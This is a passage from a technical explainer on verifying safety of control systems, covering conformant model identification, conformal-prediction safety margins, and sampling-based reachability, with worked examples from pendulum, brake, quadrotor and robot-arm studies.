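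Sometimes no amount of data can determine which source of uncertainty is responsible. If the engineers also allow the braking command to be wrong by up to $\alpha_u$, this widens the set by $0.5\alpha_u$ per step, exactly as a disturbance of that size would. ConfID, the method in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026), breaks such ties with a tiny random change to the costs, so chance would decide whether the uncertainty in this model is attributed to the command or the disturbance.

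Their simulated pendulum shows how much model error a fitted set may have to account for. The pendulum is 5% longer than the model assumes, and the model includes uncertainty in torque, disturbance and noise but not in length. At an angle of 0.3 radians, the wrong length changes the angular acceleration by about 0.14 rad/s², more than the real torque disturbance, which never exceeds 0.1 rad/s². The fitted sets can still describe the pendulum's possible readings correctly when used together. But an engineer who used the torque bound alone in a model of another pendulum would be attributing an error in length to the motor.

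### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

How closely a model must match the real system depends on what engineers want to prove. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fit models for three relations, each stricter than the one before.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every possible output, one step at a time | Limits on the outputs at each step, such as a minimum distance to a wall |
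| Trace conformance | Every possible sequence of outputs, as a whole | Also rules that connect outputs at different times |
| Simulation conformance | Every possible sequence of states and outputs together | Also rules about states that the outputs do not show |

Reachset conformance requires $\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{real}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model})$ at every step $k$, for every initial state and input in use. The other two relations require the same containment for sets of whole sequences.

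Checking each step separately, as the reachset test does, is weaker than checking the whole sequence, as the trace test does. Consider a pendulum hanging at rest. In the model, the only uncertainty is a disturbance that moves the pendulum to an angle of either $a$ or $-a$ in the first step. The pendulum has no speed yet, so it is still at that angle at the second step. The reachable set is therefore $\{-a, a\}$ at both steps. A measured sequence of $a$ followed by $-a$ passes the reachset test but fails the trace test, because neither disturbance produces it.

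If the real pendulum can produce that sequence, we can still use the model to prove that the angle never exceeds $a$ during these two steps. But the model would also lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the pendulum always stays on one side. Collision avoidance usually needs only a limit at each step, so reachset conformance is enough. A rule such as "once the pressure has risen, it does not fall within a second" needs trace conformance. If the sensors measure only the pendulum's angle, proving a limit on its speed requires simulation conformance, because a model can reproduce every angle and still be wrong about the speed.

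Fitting a model for simulation conformance requires measurements of the full state. ConfID restarts the model at each measured state and checks that it can reach the next measured state. If the measurements are noisy, the result applies to the measured states rather than the true ones.

The stricter conformance relations can be quicker to fit. For a simulated quadrotor with 200 runs of 20 steps, ConfID took on average 98 seconds for reachset conformance, 4.8 seconds for trace conformance and 1.2 seconds for simulation conformance. The reachset program has to find a separate sequence of uncertainty values for each reading, starting from the beginning of the run, whereas the trace program finds one sequence that reproduces all the readings in a run.

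### Why the solver matters

Overestimating the reachable set during fitting can hide an uncertainty set that is too small, although in set propagation an overestimate normally makes the result more cautious. Suppose a measured speed is 0.5 m/s above the nominal one, and the reachability solver overestimates the range by 0.1 m/s on each side. The computed set will contain the reading even if the uncertain variables account for only 0.4 m/s of the difference. The model then seems conformant, although its exact reachable set excludes a speed that the vehicle reached.

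This does no harm while the engineers keep the same solver, because its overestimate is part of every later result. If they switch to a better one that overestimates by 0.02 m/s, the computed set shrinks to 0.42 m/s on each side and no longer contains the measured speed. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the solver used for verification to be the same as the one used for fitting, or more over-approximative. A more over-approximative solver is safe only if its sets contain the old ones, since a larger set can still leave out a corner of a smaller one. Splitting the initial set into smaller parts, as Shen and Chou do, could violate this condition even with the same program. The linearisation behind this problem causes no error if the model is linear.

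ConfID removes the condition for nonlinear models. It fits the sets to a linear approximation, calculates how far that approximation can deviate from the nonlinear model, and adds an uncertainty of at least this size to the equations of motion and output. At every step, some value of the added uncertainty exactly cancels the linearisation error, so the nonlinear model can reproduce any run of the approximation. The nonlinear model's exact reachable set therefore contains the data, and any solver that over-approximates that set is suitable.

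Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested this correction on the quadrotor at five levels of disturbance. Without it, coverage under simulation conformance (the share of runs that the model reproduces) was about 90% at the lowest level and 70% at the highest. The corrected models reproduced every run used for fitting and about 96% of the unseen ones. The correction enlarged the reachable sets by 7% to 30%. Standard solvers enlarge them further because they account for the linearisation error again.

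The correction sometimes failed for an industrial robot arm. Friction in the arm's joints changes abruptly near zero speed, and the calculated limit on the linearisation error could grow without bound over several steps. This happened with the models fitted for simulation conformance, so their coverage in the other two tests is known only for the linearised version.

### From measured runs to unseen ones

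A finite set of runs can show that a model is not conformant, but cannot prove that it is, because the next run may be different. It can, however, support a statistical guarantee. If ConfID fits $d$ sizes to $n$ runs, the probability that the model reproduces a new run, averaged over possible data sets, is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

This is because, if we fit the model to all $n+1$ runs, including the new one, the solution of the linear program depends on at most $d$ of them, where $d$ is the number of unknown sizes. Removing any other run leaves the solution unchanged. The new run is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the chance that the solution depends on it is at most $d/(n+1)$. If the solution doesn't depend on it, fitting without the new run gives the same model, which contains that run. With the two unknown sizes of the braking example and $n = 99$ runs, the average coverage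 is at least 98%.

An average does not protect an engineer who happens to collect an unlucky data set. A second formula gives the confidence that the coverage is at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$\text{confidence} \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}$$

The pendulum model has five uncertainty-set sizes to fit for reachset and trace conformance. Fitting them to 500 runs gives at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

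These formulas don't assume a particular disturbance distribution, but they require the runs to be independent and to come from the same conditions as later use. Each run counts as one sample, however many readings it contains. The proof also requires the optimal sizes to be unique, which is another reason to break ties randomly.

In simulation, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fitted 2,400 pendulum models to different data sets. Only 5 had coverage below the level guaranteed at 99% confidence, where up to 24 would have been acceptable.

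They also compared ConfID with a simpler method, the residual box, on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the robot arm. The residual box encloses the model's prediction errors in intervals, then rescales the intervals using runs held back for conformal prediction. The table gives the average results for the quadrotor, from 50 data sets of 200 runs each and 100 unseen runs per data set. The set sizes are relative to the first row.

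| Method and relation fitted | Unseen output sequences reproduced | Unseen state and output sequences reproduced | Relative set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfID, reachset | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| ConfID, trace | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| ConfID, simulation | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |
| Residual box, trace | 91% | 0% | 1.30 |
| Residual box, simulation | 100% | 97% | 1.75 |

The first two rows have almost the same set size, yet the reachset model reproduces no complete sequence. The braking example suggests a reason. An uncertainty of 0.02 m/s in the starting speed widens the reachable set as much as sensor noise of 0.02 m/s does, so the reachset program does not favour either. But a wrong starting speed cannot explain readings that are too high at one step and too low at the next. For the quadrotor, fitting whole sequences avoided such mistakes and made the set 1% larger, while simulation conformance enlarged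 it far more.

ConfID's coverage also varied less. Its reachset model of the quadrotor covered at least 90% of unseen runs for all 50 data sets, while the residual box fell below 90% for up to 16 of them. ConfID can use every run for fitting, whereas the residual box's guarantee depends on the few runs held back from fitting.

The robot data came from a KUKA arm with six joints. Each run was a half-second window starting at a random moment in one of 34 recorded movements. ConfID's trace-conformant model covered 98% of the unseen runs, and the residual box covered 96% with sets 10% larger. The windows for fitting and testing came from the same movements, so these figures do not measure coverage of new movements.

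To keep $d$ small, the trace model used 7 uncertainty sizes instead of at least 24, which raised the guaranteed average coverage with 200 runs from 88% to 97%. The model left out uncertainty in motor torque because including it made the linearisation bound diverge. Any torque errors in the real robot therefore had to appear as disturbance or sensor noise.

### A brake system measured on a test bench

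Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fitted a model to a real car brake. A hydraulic unit builds up pressure after a delay of 0.14 seconds, and this pressure pushes the pads against the disk. The braking torque is proportional to the pressure and to the coefficient of friction. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. They fitted the model and its uncertainty to six of the stops, and the resulting sets also contained the measurements from the other two.

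Later, the experimenters doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded one more stop. The old uncertainty sets did not cover part of the faster rise in pressure, so the experimenters updated them. They used only data from the new stop, but required each new set to contain the old one scaled by 0.99. A factor of 1 would keep all of the old set, and a factor of 0 would discard it. The table gives the bounds in the model's units.

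| Uncertain quantity | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the pressure response | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| Constant change in pressure per step | 0 | 0 |
| Change in friction per step | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the pressure reading | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Error in the torque reading | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Initial coefficient of friction | 0 | 0 |

These bounds would be misleading if read as physical measurements. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues call friction a primary source of uncertainty, and separate fits to the eight stops gave noticeably different corrections to its initial value. Yet both friction bounds are zero, apparently because attributing the variation to other quantities gave a lower objective value. The bound on torque readings nearly tripled after the experimenters altered the pressure controller, although they had not altered the torque sensor.

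The statistical guarantee is also very weak. With six sizes and six runs, the formula gives an average coverage of 1/7, or about 14%. Even this assumes that the nominal model came from other data, but the experimenters fitted it to the same six stops. Guaranteeing 95% average coverage would take 119 runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say that useful guarantees would require considerably more tests, and they present the eight stops as a demonstration of the workflow.

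### Combining models of separate parts

Manufacturers often test components before they can test the whole machine. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that reachset-conformant models of the parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The result for feedback loops requires the feedback to take at least one time step.

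One example splits a brake model into two parts. A small neural network predicts the pressure, and a physical model predicts the torque from the pressure. Each part has its own fitted uncertainty. If the network's set contains the real pressure, and the physical model's set for that pressure contains the real torque, then passing the whole pressure set through the physical model gives a set that contains the real torque. The combined model can fail only if at least one part fails, so by the union bound its chance of missing a run is at most the sum of the parts' chances.

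The combined guarantee needs as much data as the guarantee for one large model with the same total number of sizes. The pressure model here has 18 sizes and the friction model has 3, so eight runs give no guarantee, and a 95% guarantee would take 419 runs. The combined model's torque sets were also wider than those of the friction model with measured pressures, because they include the uncertainty of the pressure prediction.

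The proof depends on passing the second model every combination of values in the first model's sets, including sequences that the first model cannot produce. A joint simulation of the two models would omit those sequences. For example, if a second component subtracts successive angles of the pendulum described above, the real angles $a$ and $-a$ give a change of $-2a$. A joint simulation would give zero, because the pendulum model always stays at the same angle. The brake avoids this problem because the predicted torque depends only on the current pressure.

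Tests of a part must also resemble the conditions it will meet inside the machine. All eight stops used the same pressure command of 54 bar. Even hundreds more stops with that command would not extend the guarantee to a driver who pumps the brake pedal.

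## Safety margins calibrated on the total error

Conformant identification has to attribute every measured deviation to some variable in the model, even if that variable is not the real cause. Engineers can avoid this step by comparing the closest approach to failure that the value function predicts with the one a run achieves. They then correct for the difference, whatever its cause. The difference is the *shortfall*:

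$$s = \tilde{V}(x) - J(x)$$

Here $J(x)$ is the smallest value of $\ell$ during a run from the state $x$. In the nested comparison, the solver predicted that the vehicle would stop 4.3 m from the wall, but it stopped 1.5 m away, a shortfall of 2.8 m. If no run had a larger shortfall, engineers could subtract 2.8 m from every computed value and ignore the causes.

### Learning the shortfall from replays

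The shortfall usually varies from state to state. Vertovec and colleagues estimate it with a Gaussian process. In their pursuit game, the shortfall at the state discussed earlier was 0.035, the difference between the computed value of 0.025 and the replayed value of −0.01. They replayed the game from 1,000 random states and times and fitted several kinds of regression model to the shortfalls. In cross-validation, the Gaussian processes had a root-mean-square error of 0.027, compared with 0.032 for the best decision trees and 0.042 to 0.047 for linear regression and support vector machines.

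They then subtracted the predicted shortfall from the value at every grid node and computed new steering commands from the corrected values. In 1,000 test replays, the root-mean-square difference between computed and replayed values fell from 0.0481 to 0.016 without a finer grid. But 0.016 is an average and individual errors can be larger, so a state with a corrected value of 0.01 could still be unsafe.

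In these replays, both vehicles steer according to the flawed solution. If the pursuer steers badly, the replay understates the danger. Suppose a perfect pursuer could reduce the value at the state above to −0.05. The true overestimate would then be 0.075, but the replay would show only 0.035.

The same correction can include known changes to the model. Vertovec and colleagues changed the speeds of the two vehicles, kept the old value function and fitted a new Gaussian process each time. Small changes did not necessarily make the Gaussian process's predictions much worse, but doubling both speeds did. They conclude that such a change requires a new value function.

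The paper also proposes using the standard deviation of the Gaussian process to decide when a filter should intervene. A small standard deviation means that the replays included similar states, so the correction is more reliable. However, the printed rule lets the unverified controller act only when the standard deviation is *above* a threshold, where the correction is least reliable. The inequality appears to be reversed. The experiments would not have revealed this because they did not include a filter.

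Vertovec and colleagues see no reason to expect the shortfalls to be Gaussian, although their 95% intervals worked well in the tests. A guarantee requires a method that does not depend on the distribution.

### A margin from 99 runs

Conformal prediction is such a method. Suppose engineers make 99 calibration runs and accept a 5% error rate. They sort the 99 shortfalls and use the 95th smallest as the margin $q$. For $n$ runs and an error rate $\alpha$, the rank is

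$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the new run and the 99 calibration runs all took place under the same conditions, the new shortfall is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds $q$ only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under constant conditions are exchangeable.

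If the 95th smallest shortfall is 2 m, the engineers subtract 2 m from every computed value, and at 10 m/s the filter brakes 12 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The four largest shortfalls could be 3 m or 30 m without changing the margin, so the method does not limit how large the shortfall can be in the remaining 5% of runs.

As with conformant models, the 95% is an average over possible data sets. For any one set of 99 runs, the margin has about a 44% chance of covering fewer than 95% of future runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, use a stricter rule. They find the largest $k$ for which

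$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

and use the $(k+1)$-th largest error as the margin. The coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 99 runs and 95% confidence, $k$ is 1, so the margin is the 98th smallest shortfall instead of the 95th. With fewer than 59 runs, even the largest shortfall is not enough.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times, using 100 runs each time. Coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of repetitions with the ordinary rule and 3.7% with the stricter one. The stricter rule increased the volume of their reachable sets by 27%, but by only 3% with 5,000 runs.

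Conformal prediction produced an empty safe set in Wang and colleagues' pendulum experiment. The method bounded the model's error at each instant, and the safety game assumed that the error always took its worst value within that bound. A margin on the shortfall instead applies to the outcome of a whole run, in which errors at different instants may partly cancel.

### Verifying neural value functions by simulation

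For a value function stored in a neural network, simulated runs are cheap, so engineers can demand much lower error rates. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct a DeepReach network by subtracting the same margin everywhere:

1. Pick $N$ random states whose learned value is above the current margin. In the first round, pick them from all states.
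2. Simulate the network's own safe control from each one.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the margin to the highest learned value among the failures and start again with new states.
4. Stop when a whole batch contains no failures.

The target is a set in which at most 0.1% of states are unsafe, with an accepted chance of $10^{-16}$ that the result is wrong. The formula then gives a batch size of $N = 75{,}683$ states. If more than 0.1% of the states in the remaining set led to failure, the chance of seeing no failures in a batch that large would be about $10^{-33}$. In practice, the procedure finished in three or four rounds.

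The first test used a deliberately undertrained network to steer a car around a circular obstacle. The margin was 0.37 m, larger than the obstacle's 0.25 m radius. Most of the errors occurred at one heading, but the margin shrank the safe set at every heading. A second network was then used to sort the states into ten groups by expected error, and giving each group its own margin increased the volume of the safe set by 35%. For a fully trained network, the margin was −0.0016 m. The network had slightly underestimated the safe set, so the correction enlarged it.

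For three cars with nine state variables in total, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Lin and Bansal then simulated a million states from the remaining set, and about five failed.

A single failure at a high learned value can greatly reduce the certified set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ simulations fail, the unsafe fraction of the set is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where

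$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The certified set is 45% larger, but up to 0.026% of it may be unsafe, which is 26 times the earlier limit.

Huang and colleagues use the same sum to choose a margin. Lin and Bansal prove that the similarity arises because the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation, the sampling method behind their earlier procedure.

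Unlike the deterministic certificates for neural value functions, these methods work for large networks and need no bound on the equation residual. However, they allow a small fraction of the set to be unsafe.

### Which errors the runs contain

A margin covers only the errors that affect the calibration runs.

| Calibration runs | Numerical error | Disturbances | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations of the model without disturbances | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
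| Simulations of the model with random disturbances | Covered | Covered as simulated | Not covered |
| Runs on the real machine | Covered | Covered as they occurred | Covered for the states and commands tested |

Lin and Bansal simulate the same law of motion the network was trained on, without disturbances, so their margin covers only numerical error. They leave worst-case disturbances to future work. In the nested comparison, such a simulation would have shown a shortfall of only 0.3 m, compared with 2.8 m for the real vehicle.

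Hardware runs include all three sources and any interaction between them, so engineers do not need to add up separate effects, such as those of worn brakes and a slope, and do not count any error twice. But hardware runs are slow. At five minutes each, without a break, the 59 runs needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence would take about five hours. The 2,995 runs needed for 99.9% coverage with the same confidence would take more than ten days, and 75,683 runs would take about 263 days.

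Calibration runs can also be dangerous, because the engineers want to learn how the machine fails. For the braking vehicle, they can define the wall in software and measure how far past it the vehicle stops.

Like other probabilistic guarantees, a margin calibrated on random disturbances does not cover an attacker who chooses them.

### A filter that changes after calibration

A calibrated margin affects when the filter intervenes and therefore which states the machine visits. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied this problem in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with ten state variables. The ordinary controller drove forward without avoiding other vehicles. Five neural value functions, trained by reinforcement learning from different random starting weights, acted as safety filters.

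The calibration procedure runs the filtered system with a switching threshold of zero, picks one state from each of 10,000 runs, and simulates the safe control from there. The error is how far the learned value exceeds the simulated value. Each filter then intervenes when the predicted next value is at or below the filter's margin. The table shows the results of 50 test runs with a 6% error rate. These value functions multiply distances by ten, so a margin of 1 corresponds to 0.1 units on a road 2 units wide.

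| Safety filter | Margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, one network per intervention | – | 6% |
| Ensemble, new choice at every step | – | 4% |

A larger margin is not always safer when the safe control is learned. Of the five networks, Network 2 has the largest margin and the most violations. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai attribute this to its early interventions. Its large margin means that the safe control often takes over far from any obstacle, in states that were rare in training, where it can behave unpredictably.

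The margin also does not account for the effect of discounting. Both the learned and the simulated values are discounted, which can make an unsafe state look safe. The margin covers the difference between the two values, so more calibration runs would not fix this problem.

The ensemble lets the ordinary controller continue if *any* of the five networks gives a positive value after subtracting its margin, which favours the most optimistic network. If each has a 6% chance of overestimating by more than its margin, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 30%. In the tests, the ensemble still performed much better than network 2. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai write that it matches network 3, the best of the five. Their table shows two violations for the ensemble and one for network 3, but 50 runs are too few to show whether their performance really differs.

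To account for the changed filter, they calibrate a second time. They fix the margins, run the final system from new random starting states and count the failures. This test uses the actual distances to obstacles, so it also avoids the problem with discounting. If the 50 runs above served as the test, the two violations would show, with 95% confidence, that the ensemble is safe in at least 88% of runs. Any later change to the margin, the networks or the ordinary controller would require another test.

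### Calibrated predictions for unknown dynamics

Conformal prediction can also replace the error bounds in a reachability calculation. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the motion of a system whose dynamics they treat as unknown. They then compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded runs under the final controller and add a calibrated margin to each predicted state. A starting state passes if none of the enlarged predictions from it overlaps the failure set.

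A run of 50 steps needs 50 margins that all hold at once. One option is to divide the allowed error rate of 10% equally between the steps, which gives 0.2% per step. The margin at each step is then the second-largest of the 1,000 errors at that step. Beyond 100 steps, the rate per step is below 0.1% and 1,000 runs are too few. The other option is to multiply the error at each step by a weight and calibrate on the largest weighted error in each run. Ma and colleagues use 100 runs to choose the weights and 900 to set the margins. The second option works for any number of steps, but the two gave similar results in most of their tests.

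They test 2,000 new starting states and compute a lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

$$\Big(\hat{p} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of starting states that pass. With $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is at most 82.9%, even if every starting state passes. Most of the gap from 100% comes from $\alpha$, and a larger calibration set would allow a smaller $\alpha$.

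The formula multiplies by $1-\alpha$ because the theorem assumes that the margin holds with 90% probability from *every* starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, and the runs outside the margin might all begin from states that pass. Subtracting the error rates instead, as in the union bound, would avoid the assumption. If every state passes, this gives 82.0%, only slightly lower than the formula's result. If only half of them pass, it gives 32% instead of 40%.

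Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone. They trained each controller to keep the enlarged predictions away from the failure set. In the pole task, the method guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. Some of those methods matched it in the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

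Huang and colleagues designed their method for controllers that change after calibration. They fit a linear model to 100 runs. For 100 further runs, they predict the whole trajectory from the starting state and the commands given, and record the largest prediction error, measured in standard deviations. The reachable set at each step is the set of predictions for *all* allowed starting states and commands, plus a margin for the prediction error. One margin covers the whole run, so longer runs do not need more calibration data.

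In a linear system, part of the prediction error comes from noise and part from model error. The noise part does not depend on the controller, as long as the noise itself does not. The model error part does depend on the controller, but it is small if the model is accurate. The experiment compared this method with two that calibrate on the states themselves. One measures how far each state lies outside the set of predictions, and the other draws a box around the recorded states. The simulated system had five state variables, and each run lasted five steps. The target was for 95% of new runs to stay inside the sets, and the table shows the average share that did.

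| Conditions in the new runs | Prediction error | Distance outside predictions | Box around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starting states at the corners of the allowed set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Different controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start with a constant extreme command | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The more reliable sets are about six times as large in volume, or about 1.4 times as wide in each of the five directions. They are still much smaller than the matrix-zonotope sets of Alanwar and colleagues, which were 2.6 times as large in one comparison and 47 million times as large in another, even though that method used the true noise limit. The matrix-zonotope sets are larger partly because they must contain every possible run, while the calibrated sets must contain only 95% of runs.

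These results do not prove that the margin holds for every controller. If the model error can change the score by at most $\rho$ in any allowed run, adding $2\rho$ to the margin makes the guarantee valid for all controllers. Huang and colleagues do not yet have a way to find $\rho$ from data.

### Changed conditions and average coverage

Conformal prediction does not detect changes in conditions. Suppose the 99 calibration stops were on dry roads, and 10% of later stops are on ice. If the margin is too small for every stop on ice, overall coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%. The engineers could restore the guarantee by collecting new calibration runs with the same share of icy stops as in use, but they would need to know that share.

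Even if conditions stay the same, a margin that meets its target on average can fail nearly every time in some group of states. Suppose 4% of runs cross a steep ramp, each with a shortfall of 5 m, while the shortfall in other runs never exceeds 1 m. A margin of 1 m covers the other 96% of runs, so it meets a 95% target but fails on every run that crosses the ramp.

This matters particularly for safety filters, because they hand over control at the boundary of the safe set. If a fifth of the calibration runs begin near the boundary and all the large shortfalls occur there, an overall error rate of 5% means a rate of 25% near the boundary. Engineers can avoid this by starting the calibration runs where the filter would intervene, or by calibrating on complete runs of the filtered system, as Tabbara, Yang and Sibai do in their second test.

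Engineers can give each group of states its own guarantee by setting a separate margin for each group. Each group then needs enough runs, and engineers must choose the groups without using the runs that set the margins. A guarantee for every individual state would require repeated runs from each state, which is impossible when the states form a continuum.

### When coverage implies an accurate set

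A set that contains 99% of runs may still miss states far outside it. If the other 1% end 10 m away, behind an obstacle, the set has the promised coverage but is misleading about where the machine can go. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, work out when high coverage ensures that the set doesn't miss such distant states.

They assume that the initial set has no thin spikes, that the law of motion has a Lipschitz constant $L$, and that the sampling density is everywhere at least a fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density. Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $T$ the duration and $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. Consider a ball of radius $r$ around any reachable state:

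1. By Grönwall's inequality, two trajectories can separate by at most a factor of $\exp(LT)$. Every run that begins within $r\exp(-LT)$ of the right starting state therefore ends in the ball.
2. Because the initial set has no thin spikes, it contains at least a fraction $2^{-n}$ of this smaller ball of starting states, provided that the ball is not too large.
3. The probability of starting there, and so of ending within $r$ of the chosen state, is at least

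$$\Gamma = \rho\, 2^{-n} \exp(-nLT)\,\Big(\frac{r}{R}\Big)^n.$$

If the computed set misses less than $\Gamma$ of the probability, it cannot miss a whole ball of this size. Every reachable state is then within $r$ of the set, so enlarging the set by $r$ makes it an over-approximation.

The required coverage is extremely high. For uniform sampling with $LT = 1$ and $r = R/10$, the value of $\Gamma$ is 0.034% for two state variables and about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ for six, so 99.9% coverage guarantees nothing at this scale.

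For two state variables and 95% confidence, about 163,000 runs are always enough to come within $r$ of every reachable state. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues also prove that any method based on independent random runs needs at least 213 runs for two state variables, and about 7.3 million for six, to guarantee this accuracy with 95% confidence on every system that satisfies the assumptions. Particular systems may need far fewer runs.

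Experiments on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints measured how quickly the error falls as the number of runs increases. According to the fitted trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs for the two-joint arm, which has four state variables, and 65 times as many for the four-joint arm, which has eight. Choosing starting states that push the arm towards the edge of the known set reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but the factor still rises with the number of state variables.

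The theory covers systems without control and systems with a fixed controller, but not the set of states reachable under every allowed command signal. For that set, the probability of reaching a region also depends on how the experimenters sample the commands, and they may almost never sample the ones that lead to a dangerous region.
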